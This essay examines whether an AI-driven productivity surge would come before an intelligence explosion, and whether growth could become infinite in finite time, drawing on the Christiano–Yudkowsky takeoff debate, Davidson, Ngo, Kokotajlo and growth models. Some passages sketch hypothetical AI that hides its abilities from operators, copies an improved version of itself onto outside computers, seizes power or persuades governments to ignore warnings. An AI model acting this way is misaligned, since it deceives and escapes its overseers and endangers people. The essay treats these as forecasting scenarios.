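# Whether a productivity surge would precede an intelligence explosion, and whether growth could reach a mathematical singularity

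## The two questions and the mathematics of growth

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical episode in which AI speeds up AI development so much that years of progress take months or less. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s, and it now worries people inside the industry as well as theorists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that AI systems write most of the code in the companies that build them. A productivity surge is a different event, in which growth in output per hour worked rises well above anything on record but stays finite.

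The first question is whether a productivity surge would come before an intelligence explosion. Productivity might surge for years before AI progress exploded, or AI might race ahead while the economic statistics still looked ordinary. The second question, which an answer to the first does not settle, is whether growth could reach a mathematical singularity. Some growth equations give a quantity that becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Others give a quantity that grows extremely fast but stays finite at every date.

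### Output, productivity and doubling times

Output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, measured as gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. Productivity here means labour productivity, which is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity divides output by a combined measure of labour and capital, so it excludes gains that come only from workers having more machines.

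Output and productivity can grow at different rates. If output rises 3% in a year while hours worked fall 2%, productivity rises about 5%. If firms automated a great deal of work and laid off the workers, productivity could therefore rise a lot while output rose only modestly.

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. If the doubling time is D years, the annual growth rate is 2^(1/D) − 1. The usual shortcut, dividing 70 by D, is accurate enough at ordinary rates but not at extreme ones. For a doubling time of one year, it gives 70% instead of 100%.

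| Doubling time | Growth per year | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 years | about 2% | 1.2 |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.4 |
| 4 years | 19% | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 |

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how fast AI might transform the economy, lists past doublings of world output, using a data set from the researcher David Roodman. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, and the fastest on the list, which ended in 1977, took 15. An eight-year doubling of world output would be far faster than any of these, although individual countries have grown that fast for a while by adopting technology that existed elsewhere.

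### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Under linear growth, a quantity gains the same amount every year. If it starts at 1 and gains one unit a year, it reaches 2 after one year, 4 after two more and 8 after another four, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches about a thousand after ten years and about a million after twenty. It never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of doublings fit before any given date.

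Now let each doubling take half as long as the one before it: two years, then one year, then six months, then three. The elapsed time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, a sum that gets as close as you like to 4 and never passes it. Infinitely many doublings fit inside four years. A smooth curve through these points is

A(t) = 4 / (4 − t),

with t in years. It gives 1 at the start, 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. The curve is a hyperbola, hence the name hyperbolic growth, and at t = 4 it has a vertical asymptote. Most of the growth falls right at the end. The quantity passes a thousand about a day and a half before the four years are up, and a million about two minutes before.

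In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) takes the series from a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI supplies the labour behind Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing speed. Each doubling would make the digital researchers twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. Ord also lists the obstacles: Moore's Law has needed ever more labour and capital, chips have physical limits, and each new generation takes time to produce.

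In the growth equation that economists commonly use, a single exponent determines which of these cases applies, and any value above 1 gives a hyperbola. Hyperbolic growth is one form of super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate rises without limit and doubling times shrink towards zero. Growth reaches a singularity only if the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third of a year, the next a quarter, and so on. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date, even though it eventually overtakes every exponential. Ord gives a family of equations that behave this way.

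### Why order and shape are independent

Finite growth can come without fair warning, and growth towards a singularity need not come as a shock.

If the halving series starts more slowly and is applied to world output, output doubles in eight years, then in four, then two, then one, and so on, becoming infinite at the end of the sixteenth year. Growth averages 9% a year over the first eight years and 19% over the next four. This model has a mathematical singularity, but fifteen years of conspicuous growth come before the final year, when output would have to do the impossible and become infinite. The model even counts as a slow takeoff under a test that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed, which requires a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling.

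Conversely, Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a surprise that involves no acceleration, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly from a very low level. People notice differences near their own level much more readily than differences far below it, so for a long time the machines seem to make little progress. Then machine intelligence crosses the fairly narrow human range and keeps rising. Sandberg adds that the power of intelligence to affect the world may also rise much faster than intelligence itself, in which case the jump would be real and would show up in output. This is a toy model, and it supports only the logical point that steady, finite progress can still surprise people.

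The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg reviews, fitted a few exponential growth modes to about two million years of estimated world output. Output doubled roughly every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era, and faster still in the industrial era. The growth rate was roughly constant within each era, but each transition took less time than output had typically taken to double in the previous era.

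Daniel Kokotajlo, for the research project AI Impacts, applied a version of Christiano's test to the same kind of data. He looked for periods in which world output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The estimates for those millennia are too sparse to support firm conclusions. Still, a doubling in a thousand years is growth of about 0.07% a year, which is far from infinite, and no milder acceleration seems to have preceded it.

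### What "singularity" means

Much of the confusion between order and shape comes from the word "singularity". Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature and identified three main groups: an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, a limit to prediction, and accelerating change. He complained that some people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and dismiss the subject as unphysical.

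The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. His argument relies on a feedback loop, but it specifies no growth rate and does not require anything to become infinite.

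The idea of a limit to prediction comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that people would have to discard their existing models of the world when greater-than-human intelligence arrived. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate past that point. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

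Vinge expected to see symptoms before the singularity, as automation took over higher and higher levels of work and technological unemployment finally arrived. Yet he thought the event that set off the runaway would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He distinguished the singularity from mere abundance, and thought that without superhuman intelligence, technology would bring a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. He called the runaway exponential but gave no equation. Sandberg points out that the same feedback can produce either a finite-time singularity or acceleration without one, depending on the function used to model it.

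Accelerating change is the loosest of the three senses. It covers any exponential or faster growth of technology and the economic and social change that accompanies it. Sandberg associates it with the futurists Ray Kurzweil and John Smart. The earliest use of "singularity" in this setting seems closest to this sense. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress that appeared to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge took the remark to be about normal progress, without superhuman minds.

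Sandberg's other entries include self-improving technology, a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by complexity, and the inflexion point at which growth starts to slow. The last entry on his list is a literal mathematical singularity, in which the rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find this plausible, though he names the physicist Frank Tipler as a possible exception. In Tipler's Omega Point theory, a collapsing universe reaches an infinite state of information at its end.

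Ord, writing about the current generation of models, is also unsure whether anyone in the field expects growth to actually become infinite. People who use hyperbolic models mostly claim that the curve could fit a substantial part of the actual growth path. The practical disagreement about the shape of growth is therefore about how long the curve would fit and what path growth would follow afterward.

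### Takeoff in capability and takeoff in impact

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), sorted takeoffs by length, and Kokotajlo treats his categories as common usage. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Other authors use different definitions. If world output doubled over four years, then over two, then over one, the three doublings would take seven years, which would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test but a moderate one by Bostrom's.

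Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates capability takeoff, the speed at which AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence, from impact takeoff, the speed at which their effect on the world grows from significant to transformative. His main measure of capability takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. For impact takeoff, he uses the time annual world GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Whether a productivity surge would precede an intelligence explosion therefore depends on which takeoff would become visible first, since the surge is a change in impact and the explosion is a change in capability.

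Davidson argues that a fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely but does not guarantee it. Regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles might keep very advanced AI out of most of the economy and take decades to overcome. Chan and colleagues similarly allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

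Impact can also take off faster than capability. If businesses adopt each new generation of AI with less delay than the last, the effects of several generations could arrive close together. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks almost all economic use of AI until a system with aims of its own suddenly takes power from humanity, with no earlier sign in GDP. He considers impact more important than capability and harder to forecast, and his impact figures leave out various delays that could slow adoption.

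## The case that a productivity surge comes first

Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) makes the best-known case for this order of events. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated it in a long written exchange, which opens with Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage comments on the essay. Both expect AI to become powerful enough to transform the world, but they disagree about what the world will look like just before that.

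Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly less intelligent one. The weaker AI would be almost as useful, so it would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The same holds for the AI before that one, and so on back towards the present. Christiano therefore expects growth to pass through intermediate rates, such as 30% a year, and argues against the view that it would leap straight from 3% to 3,000%.

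The profit motive gives investors a reason to fund the weaker machines in this chain. Suppose it is worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because investors would have had six months of enormous profits. Weaker systems would therefore already be earning money when the strongest ones arrived.

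He called this a slow takeoff, though he expected the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to last years, not decades. By "slow" he meant that large effects would come early relative to superintelligence, not that they would come gently.

### The four-year test

Christiano states the argument as a testable prediction that world output will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, an eight-year doubling before its first two-year doubling begins, and so on. If the two intervals could overlap, the test would be passed almost automatically, because output at least doubles over any four years that contain a one-year doubling, unless output falls in the other three years.

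A doubling in four years means average growth of 19% a year, a rate the world economy has never reached. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. The fastest doubling on Roodman's list took almost four times as long as the one Christiano predicts. If Christiano is right, statisticians will see at least four years of unprecedented growth before output doubles in a single year.

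Christiano was not certain of this, and put the chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years at about 30%. In the exchange with Yudkowsky he also proposed a lower threshold, a single year of 10% growth in world output before any AI catastrophe, and called that very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic year, but agreed that 10% growth clearly due to widespread AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

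### Whether past growth fits the pattern

The same four-to-one pattern can hold or fail over any length of time, so historians' estimates of output are evidence for or against it. The two ancient exceptions that Kokotajlo found come from AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020).

No period since 3000 BC breaks the pattern, but the 300 years after 1300 come close. Output doubled in those years but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. The period fits the pattern only because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

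AI Impacts took its figures from a Wikipedia series based mostly on estimates that the economist J. Bradford DeLong published in 1998. The earlier of the two exceptions is a doubling that took 6,000 years, so it counts only if output had not already doubled within a span of 24,000 years or less. AI Impacts ruled out an earlier doubling of that kind by extrapolating from growth late in the preceding era. Output then appears to have grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years, and a doubling required $1.8 billion, which would have taken 45,000 years at that pace. These figures for prehistoric production are guesses rather than measurements, and modest changes to a few of them could remove the exception or create a new one. The page also has a note from May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the results is "temporarily wrong", and the note was still there after an update that September.

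The record of the past five thousand years, including the Industrial Revolution, supports Christiano. The two exceptions fall in the period when people took up farming. Those who think AI will matter as much as farming did have reason to give these cases more weight than their number suggests, though doubts about the data are a reason to give them less.

### Missing ingredients, competition and deployment

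Christiano's argument fails if AI lacks some ingredient that would turn it from nearly useless to transformative. He thinks such "secret sauce", as he calls it, is uncommon in the history of technology, and that AI applications have depended relatively little on single insights. Yudkowsky answered with counterexamples, including fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aircraft, and two DeepMind programs, AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go) and AlphaFold 2 (which predicts the shapes of proteins). He remarked that the Wrights built prototypes, but none that flew 80% slower.

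Christiano himself regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* attributes the jump in explosive power to physics. Materials store roughly a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy per kilogram. The richest chemical store and the poorest nuclear one are three orders of magnitude apart, so bomb-makers had nothing intermediate to use. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* finds no obvious analogue of this gap in AI. That is a reason to set the precedent aside, though AI could still have a gap that nobody has noticed.

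Whether a sudden jump in AI progress leaves time for a productivity surge depends on the size of the jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. By that measure, computer chess jumped a little over five years in 2007. A five-year jump would leave about 25 years for a surge if AI would otherwise take thirty years to go from slightly useful to transformative, but only about one year if it would otherwise take six.

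Competition is Christiano's main reason to expect small jumps. He attributes AlphaGo's leap to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. Easy gains remain where people have spent little, but he expected advanced AI to come from an industry that had already made them. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and about $10 billion on AI research, and he expected spending to reach trillions. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

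For the surge to come first, businesses also have to adopt weaker AI before stronger AI overtakes it. Christiano again argues by interpolation that because current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be fast, the AI in between should take an intermediate time. When Yudkowsky objected that regulation would hold back most of the gains, Christiano pointed to factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He said some governments might refuse to let anyone build these, but probably not all of them would.

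This part of the argument is the most open to challenge, because "intermediate" might mean two years or ten, and the result of the four-year test depends on which.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The standard argument for a jump comes from biology. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, and Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the same brain "technology" as humans, yet they have far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue, meaning how much more ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. He takes the human case as evidence that a small improvement in design can bring an enormous return. If AI follows that path, the "slightly worse" AI in Christiano's chain could be like a chimpanzee, close to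 the final design but of little use to an employer.

Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution did not select them for usefulness. Their survival depended little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so evolution could have missed simple changes that would have made them much better at these things. Natural selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on knowledge, while the great benefits of human intelligence go to groups. A trait that selection ignores can change abruptly once it begins to matter. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve steadily.

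Yudkowsky grants that AI may develop along a different path, but thinks human evolution still shows that in some designs a small change brings very broad ability, whatever selection happened to favour. Natural selection added relatively few genes to something like a chimpanzee, and many abilities arrived together. Brains that evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other humans could also build nuclear plants. AI developers might come across such a design before their narrower products had spread through the economy.

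*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, splits Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%, and stressed that both numbers were rough.

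He doubts the first claim partly because a small gain in memory or social skill could suddenly make culture much more valuable, even in a species under steady selection for culture. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill survives for about ten copies on average. At 95%, it survives for about twenty. Ngo gave 40% to the explanation that advanced culture is of little use to animals that lack other human-level skills, 45% to Christiano's explanation that nothing selected for advanced culture directly, and 15% to the possibility that it was too complex to evolve.

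The second claim, about AI developers, matters more. A commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that some simple changes must have existed, since humans did evolve, and said the real question is whether people would miss the equivalent changes in AI. Ngo thinks they might. Researchers neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early form of them in the book *Perceptrons*. If new ideas work better with more computing power, an idea found late produces a bigger jump than the same idea found early. Developers also leave most of the design to automatic training, which they do not understand in detail and may steer towards goals just because they are easy to measure.

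Ngo concludes that Christiano's reply is plausible but far from fully convincing. One of Ngo's footnotes gives Christiano's view some support, at least on output. An animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, but an AI with serious weaknesses can still earn money because people can fill the gaps in its abilities.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, rejects the analogy for a different reason. (The "sharp left turn" means a sudden broadening of AI's abilities.) In other animals, almost everything a generation learns disappears when its members die, and only slow genetic change carries over. Humans found a way to pass their learning on. Pope argues that the human leap came from escaping a limit specific to biological evolution, so it is little evidence about AI, which never had that limit.

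Pope and Christiano both give good reasons not to predict AI's future from the history of apes. But Christiano's argument depends on progress being smooth, and rejecting the main precedent for a jump does not provide a precedent for smooth progress.

### Thresholds and self-improvement

A jump might also come when AI crosses a threshold of universality, beyond which it could learn whatever it needed and keep improving. Christiano expects AI to cross it early and in a weak form, because designers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get universality if it is very helpful. The first universal machines would therefore be slow and expensive. Yudkowsky found this very plausible, but saw no guarantee that several years would pass between the first such machine and the same design with a hundred times the computing power.

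Self-improvement is the harder case, because feedback can turn a small difference into a large one. Christiano says in his essay that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky countered with the example of a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the design determines whether the reaction dies away or keeps growing. It dies away when each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, and keeps growing when each is 1.001 times as large.

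Christiano replied with an argument about when AI would overtake people at improving AI. At first, people do nearly all of this work, but AI's contribution grows faster than theirs and eventually equals it. He asked why this crossover would happen only once AI could double its capability in ten seconds, rather than earlier, when doubling still took a year. He estimated that AI's impact would take about a year to double at the crossover. AI might then double the speed of the whole field, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. On this argument, any system able to undergo an intelligence explosion in a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, able to undergo one in a month, so the slower explosion would have happened first.

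The reactor analogy weakens the case for a productivity surge coming first less than it seems to. When each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, the reaction takes almost 700 generations to double. It seems instantaneous only because a neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. For AI, a generation is one round of AI improving AI. If a round takes months, a system just past the threshold accelerates slowly, as Christiano expects. If it takes hours, Yudkowsky's picture is closer to the truth.

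Christiano did think a sudden, or hard, takeoff was very likely in one case, where people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started using it.

### From smooth capability to smooth output

Even if AI's capability improves smoothly, output could still fail the four-year test. In a simple model from the discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI output equals human output. Over the previous four years, AI output has risen from almost nothing to that level and human output has grown a little, so total output has already more than doubled and the economy passes the test.

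The result depends on the tripling. The table varies the pace and lets human output grow by 3% a year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Four-year test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 194% | 3.1-fold | passes |
| 3-fold | 97% | 2.2-fold | passes |
| 4-fold | 49% | 1.7-fold | fails |
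| 10-fold | 12% | 1.3-fold | fails |

Every row describes a smooth curve. The dividing line is growth of a little over threefold a year, or a doubling of AI output about every seven months. Christiano's estimate of about a year per doubling is slow enough for his conclusion to hold, but six months would be too fast. He therefore needs to assume both that growth is continuous and that AI's contribution is still growing fairly slowly when it becomes comparable with the human contribution.

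The model also counts AI output as soon as AI can produce it. In a real economy, firms must be willing and legally free to use weaker AI, and they need enough time to reorganise around it before stronger AI appears. Yudkowsky doubts regulators would let them, and Kokotajlo doubts there would be time. Weaker AI must also do work that people will pay for. Ngo's point about people filling the gaps supports this premise, but only for jobs that divide into parts. An AI that can do nine-tenths of a job adds little if the last tenth takes a person as long as the whole job did before.

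Even if the economy passed Christiano's test, the productivity surge might not have come before the intelligence explosion, because the test compares one rate of output growth with another and does not cover AI research. For example, AI could take over AI research in 2030 and compress years of progress into months. Companies could then spend 2031 to 2034 building factories and robots while output grows by 20% a year, and output could double in 2035. The economy would pass the four-year test even though the intelligence explosion came before the surge.

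Christiano's case for a surge before the explosion also requires AI to become valuable across the economy no later than it becomes able to run its own development. He expects something like this, with AI's value rising gradually in many industries while AI research is gradually automated. Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code at the companies building it, which fits his forecast of gradual automation in AI research. This is little evidence against Yudkowsky, who said in 2021 that much better coding tools within ten years would not greatly surprise him.

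## The case that AI takes off before output shows it

Christiano's opponents make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that AI's capability will jump, so the useful intermediate machines in his argument will never exist, or will exist too briefly to matter. The second is that capability will rise smoothly while output lags, because businesses take years to adopt a technology that AI researchers can use on the day it works. Jumps have been rare in the history of technology, which is evidence against the first claim but not the second. Yudkowsky makes both claims, while Kokotajlo relies mostly on the second.

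### A feedback loop inside one project

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued past midnight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript that November (MIRI, 2021).

Christiano had described the opposing view as a leap in growth from 3% a year to 3,000%. Yudkowsky said he did not expect such a leap. In his main scenario, world output keeps growing by about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so the productivity surge never happens.

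Yudkowsky sketched one way it might happen. A company uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments, some of which involve building smaller AIs. Staff then set the next version to work on its own design, and the result is much better at redesigning AI. They get excited and give it ten times the computing power. The resulting system is broadly intelligent, works out that it should hide its abilities, and builds a better version of itself on computers elsewhere. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possible path. He wanted to show that a precursor could contain 95% of the final technology but have far less than 95% of its effect.

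In this scenario, the company uses its own AI to develop the next version. It doesn't have to sell anything, win a regulator's approval or wait for other firms to reorganise, so it can repeat the process many times before the economy has absorbed even the first version. A successful design is also easy to enlarge, because the company can buy a hundred times as many processors, whereas evolution could not give an early human a brain a hundred times the size.

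Christiano's answer to such stories is that competing investors would already have paid for a slightly weaker machine. Yudkowsky doubted that they would have funded the right approach. The world might spend a trillion dollars on AI but neglect the approach that mattered, and somebody could then put $1 billion into it before anyone else had put in $100 million. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's notion of a "secret", something true and valuable that few people believe. In his reading, Christiano's forecast requires that no such secrets about AI remain when it becomes powerful. Yudkowsky accepted that this could be true but saw no reason to assume it.

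He also pointed out that an AI's behaviour can change abruptly even if its ability grows gradually. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but it no longer has that reason once it can hide everything.

### Why output might stay on trend

World output is the sum of many products, most of which pass through several stages, so a large improvement at one stage may barely raise the total. Yudkowsky's favourite example was vaccines. Researchers can already design one in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that cut the design time to an hour would add almost nothing to output. Flawless machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. A self-driving car that could handle 99% of road situations would be nearly worthless on today's roads. It might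 be very valuable in a new city that allowed no other cars, but he thought nobody could get such a city built.

He did expect exceptions where regulation was light. Bitcoin had grown enormous because it escaped regulation for long enough, and AI entertainment or coding tools might do the same. But he doubted there would be a general rise across the economy.

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, listed what would have to happen for output to double over four years before it doubled in a single year. AI capable of doubling output would have to arrive well before superintelligence and not speed up its arrival too much. Researchers would have to choose to build it, businesses would have to exploit it in many industries, and regulators would have to let them. Bensinger understood Yudkowsky to think the chance of all this was far below 30%, and Yudkowsky confirmed it.

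Long lists of conditions can mislead, because the conditions may not be independent. If AI could double the world's output, the prospect of enormous profits would make investment, adoption and favourable laws all more likely. Yudkowsky's own scenario also has several parts, including a laboratory with a machine that can transform the world even though earlier versions of the machine earned comparatively little.

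### Christiano's replies

Christiano thought it unlikely that every government would block factories, robots and the rest. He also didn't think the gains had to reach every industry. He said Google was already about 1% of the US economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to roughly 10–20%. That much growth in a few companies would show up in output even if hospitals and builders carried on as before.

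Christiano mainly objected to the idea that a powerful prototype could appear from nowhere. He argued that new inventions usually have small effects, and that by the time they have large ones they have become industries, with many competitors and steady improvement. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who joined the discussion, compared the two views using the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. In her analogy, Yudkowsky sees that flight as the arrival of general AI, which still lies ahead. Christiano sees it as something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks, and thinks the world is now in the long period of investment that followed.

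Progress in computer Go gave Yudkowsky's view some support. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then raised his estimate to about ten after rechecking the ratings. He agreed that if AI's ability to improve AI progressed as AlphaZero had, takeoff would be extremely fast. But he expected such leaps to be much rarer in technologies that, unlike computer Go, had already attracted a lot of investment.

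The researcher Carl Shulman similarly argued that increasing feedback from AI to AI research could by itself produce wildly accelerating progress, so a huge leap from one new algorithm would be an additional rare event that happened to coincide with it. His argument lowers the probability of such a leap, but not of an intelligence explosion.

Christiano also complained that he had no way to check Yudkowsky's view. He argued that if a world-ending AI could appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky replied that regulation and general sluggishness would stop most of those products from earning that much. They tried to arrange a bet on Codex, an early AI coding assistant from OpenAI. Christiano guessed that its annual value would soon reach some level below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to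 be surprised if its value stagnated for five years or jumped in two, so they could not agree on terms.

Ordinary growth figures cannot confirm Yudkowsky's view, because Christiano also expects ordinary growth until AI makes up a noticeable part of the economy. This is a real weakness in Yudkowsky's case, though it doesn't make the case false.

### A smooth curve that fails the test

AI could take off before output shows it even without a secret breakthrough. The two-part economy described earlier, in which AI output is added to human output, illustrates how little warning there can be even when growth is smooth. In this example, AI makes 1% of output at the start and the rest grows by 3% a year. The table shows annual growth in total output if AI output quadruples each year, and if it grows 2.5-fold.

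| Year | Growth of total output, AI part growing fourfold | Growth of total output, AI part growing 2.5-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 14% | 7% |
| 3 | 42% | 11% |
| 4 | 113% | 22% |
| 5 | 210% | 41% |
| 6 | 270% | 71% |
| 7 | 292% | 102% |

The first one-year doubling starts after about 2.9 years with fourfold growth and after about 5.9 years with 2.5-fold growth. As before, only the slower economy passes Christiano's four-year test.

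An economy can fail the test and still have a surge. Even in the faster economy, output grows by 14% in the second year, which would be far above any rate on record for the world. But people get less warning there than in the slower economy. Growth over the previous twelve months first reaches 10% about 1.2 years before the doubling year begins in the faster economy, and about 3.1 years before it in the slower one.

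Suppose that firms take two years to put each generation of AI to work. The output curve moves two years later and keeps its shape, so the result of the four-year test doesn't change. But in the faster economy, when AI makes 1% of output, laboratories already have AI that could make sixteen times as much once firms adopted it. The laboratories can use that AI for their own research immediately, and the test cannot detect this early access.

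When Christiano discussed this model, he thought AI's contribution was growing faster than the model's threshold between passing and failing, which is roughly threefold a year. But he expected reality to be slower than the model, mainly because people and AI working together produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. If AI handles short tasks well and people are still better at long projects, even limited AI raises output early. He thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this effect alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Another participant thought people would soon add so little that the effect could be ignored.

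Christiano expected takeoff to count as fast under some reasonable ways of valuing output and slow under others, depending on how much value they assign to AI's work on AI research. If AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world, he thought a slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

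### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Kokotajlo thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. He argues that people worried about AI should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities, but perhaps of different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why the abilities and the delays should match. He compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting the use of fossil fuels from the global temperature.

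AI might take off before output surges, partly because of cost. To replace workers throughout the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one extremely able adviser. Raising world output may also take longer than seizing power. A company that wants to raise output has to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas Hernán Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico. Rival powers might also keep their best AI off the market. And a hostile AI might not need to conquer anyone at first, if it could persuade governments to keep ignoring the few people warning about it.

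In most of these scenarios, a disaster comes before the productivity surge, but an intelligence explosion need not. Persuasion or a coup requires dangerous AI, but not an acceleration in AI progress. The scenario most relevant to which comes first is one where research tools improve each other very quickly. By the time one generation of tools has lifted world growth above 3% a year, laboratories have built several better ones, at least one of which is enough to cause the point of no return.

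Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to follow its old trend. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. Kokotajlo concluded that, on this analogy, power could change hands before growth visibly accelerated.

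Christiano disputed the history. Britain's population rose from about 2 million in the year 1000 to 3.9 million in 1500 and 8.6 million in 1700. Growth between 1000 and 1500 averaged only 0.14% a year, but at that rate the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, and the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Growth in the conquering countries was therefore unusual before it was visible in the world total. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought, and that output in the leading countries is a better measure than world output. Someone looking for an AI surge would likewise do better to watch the countries that adopt AI first.

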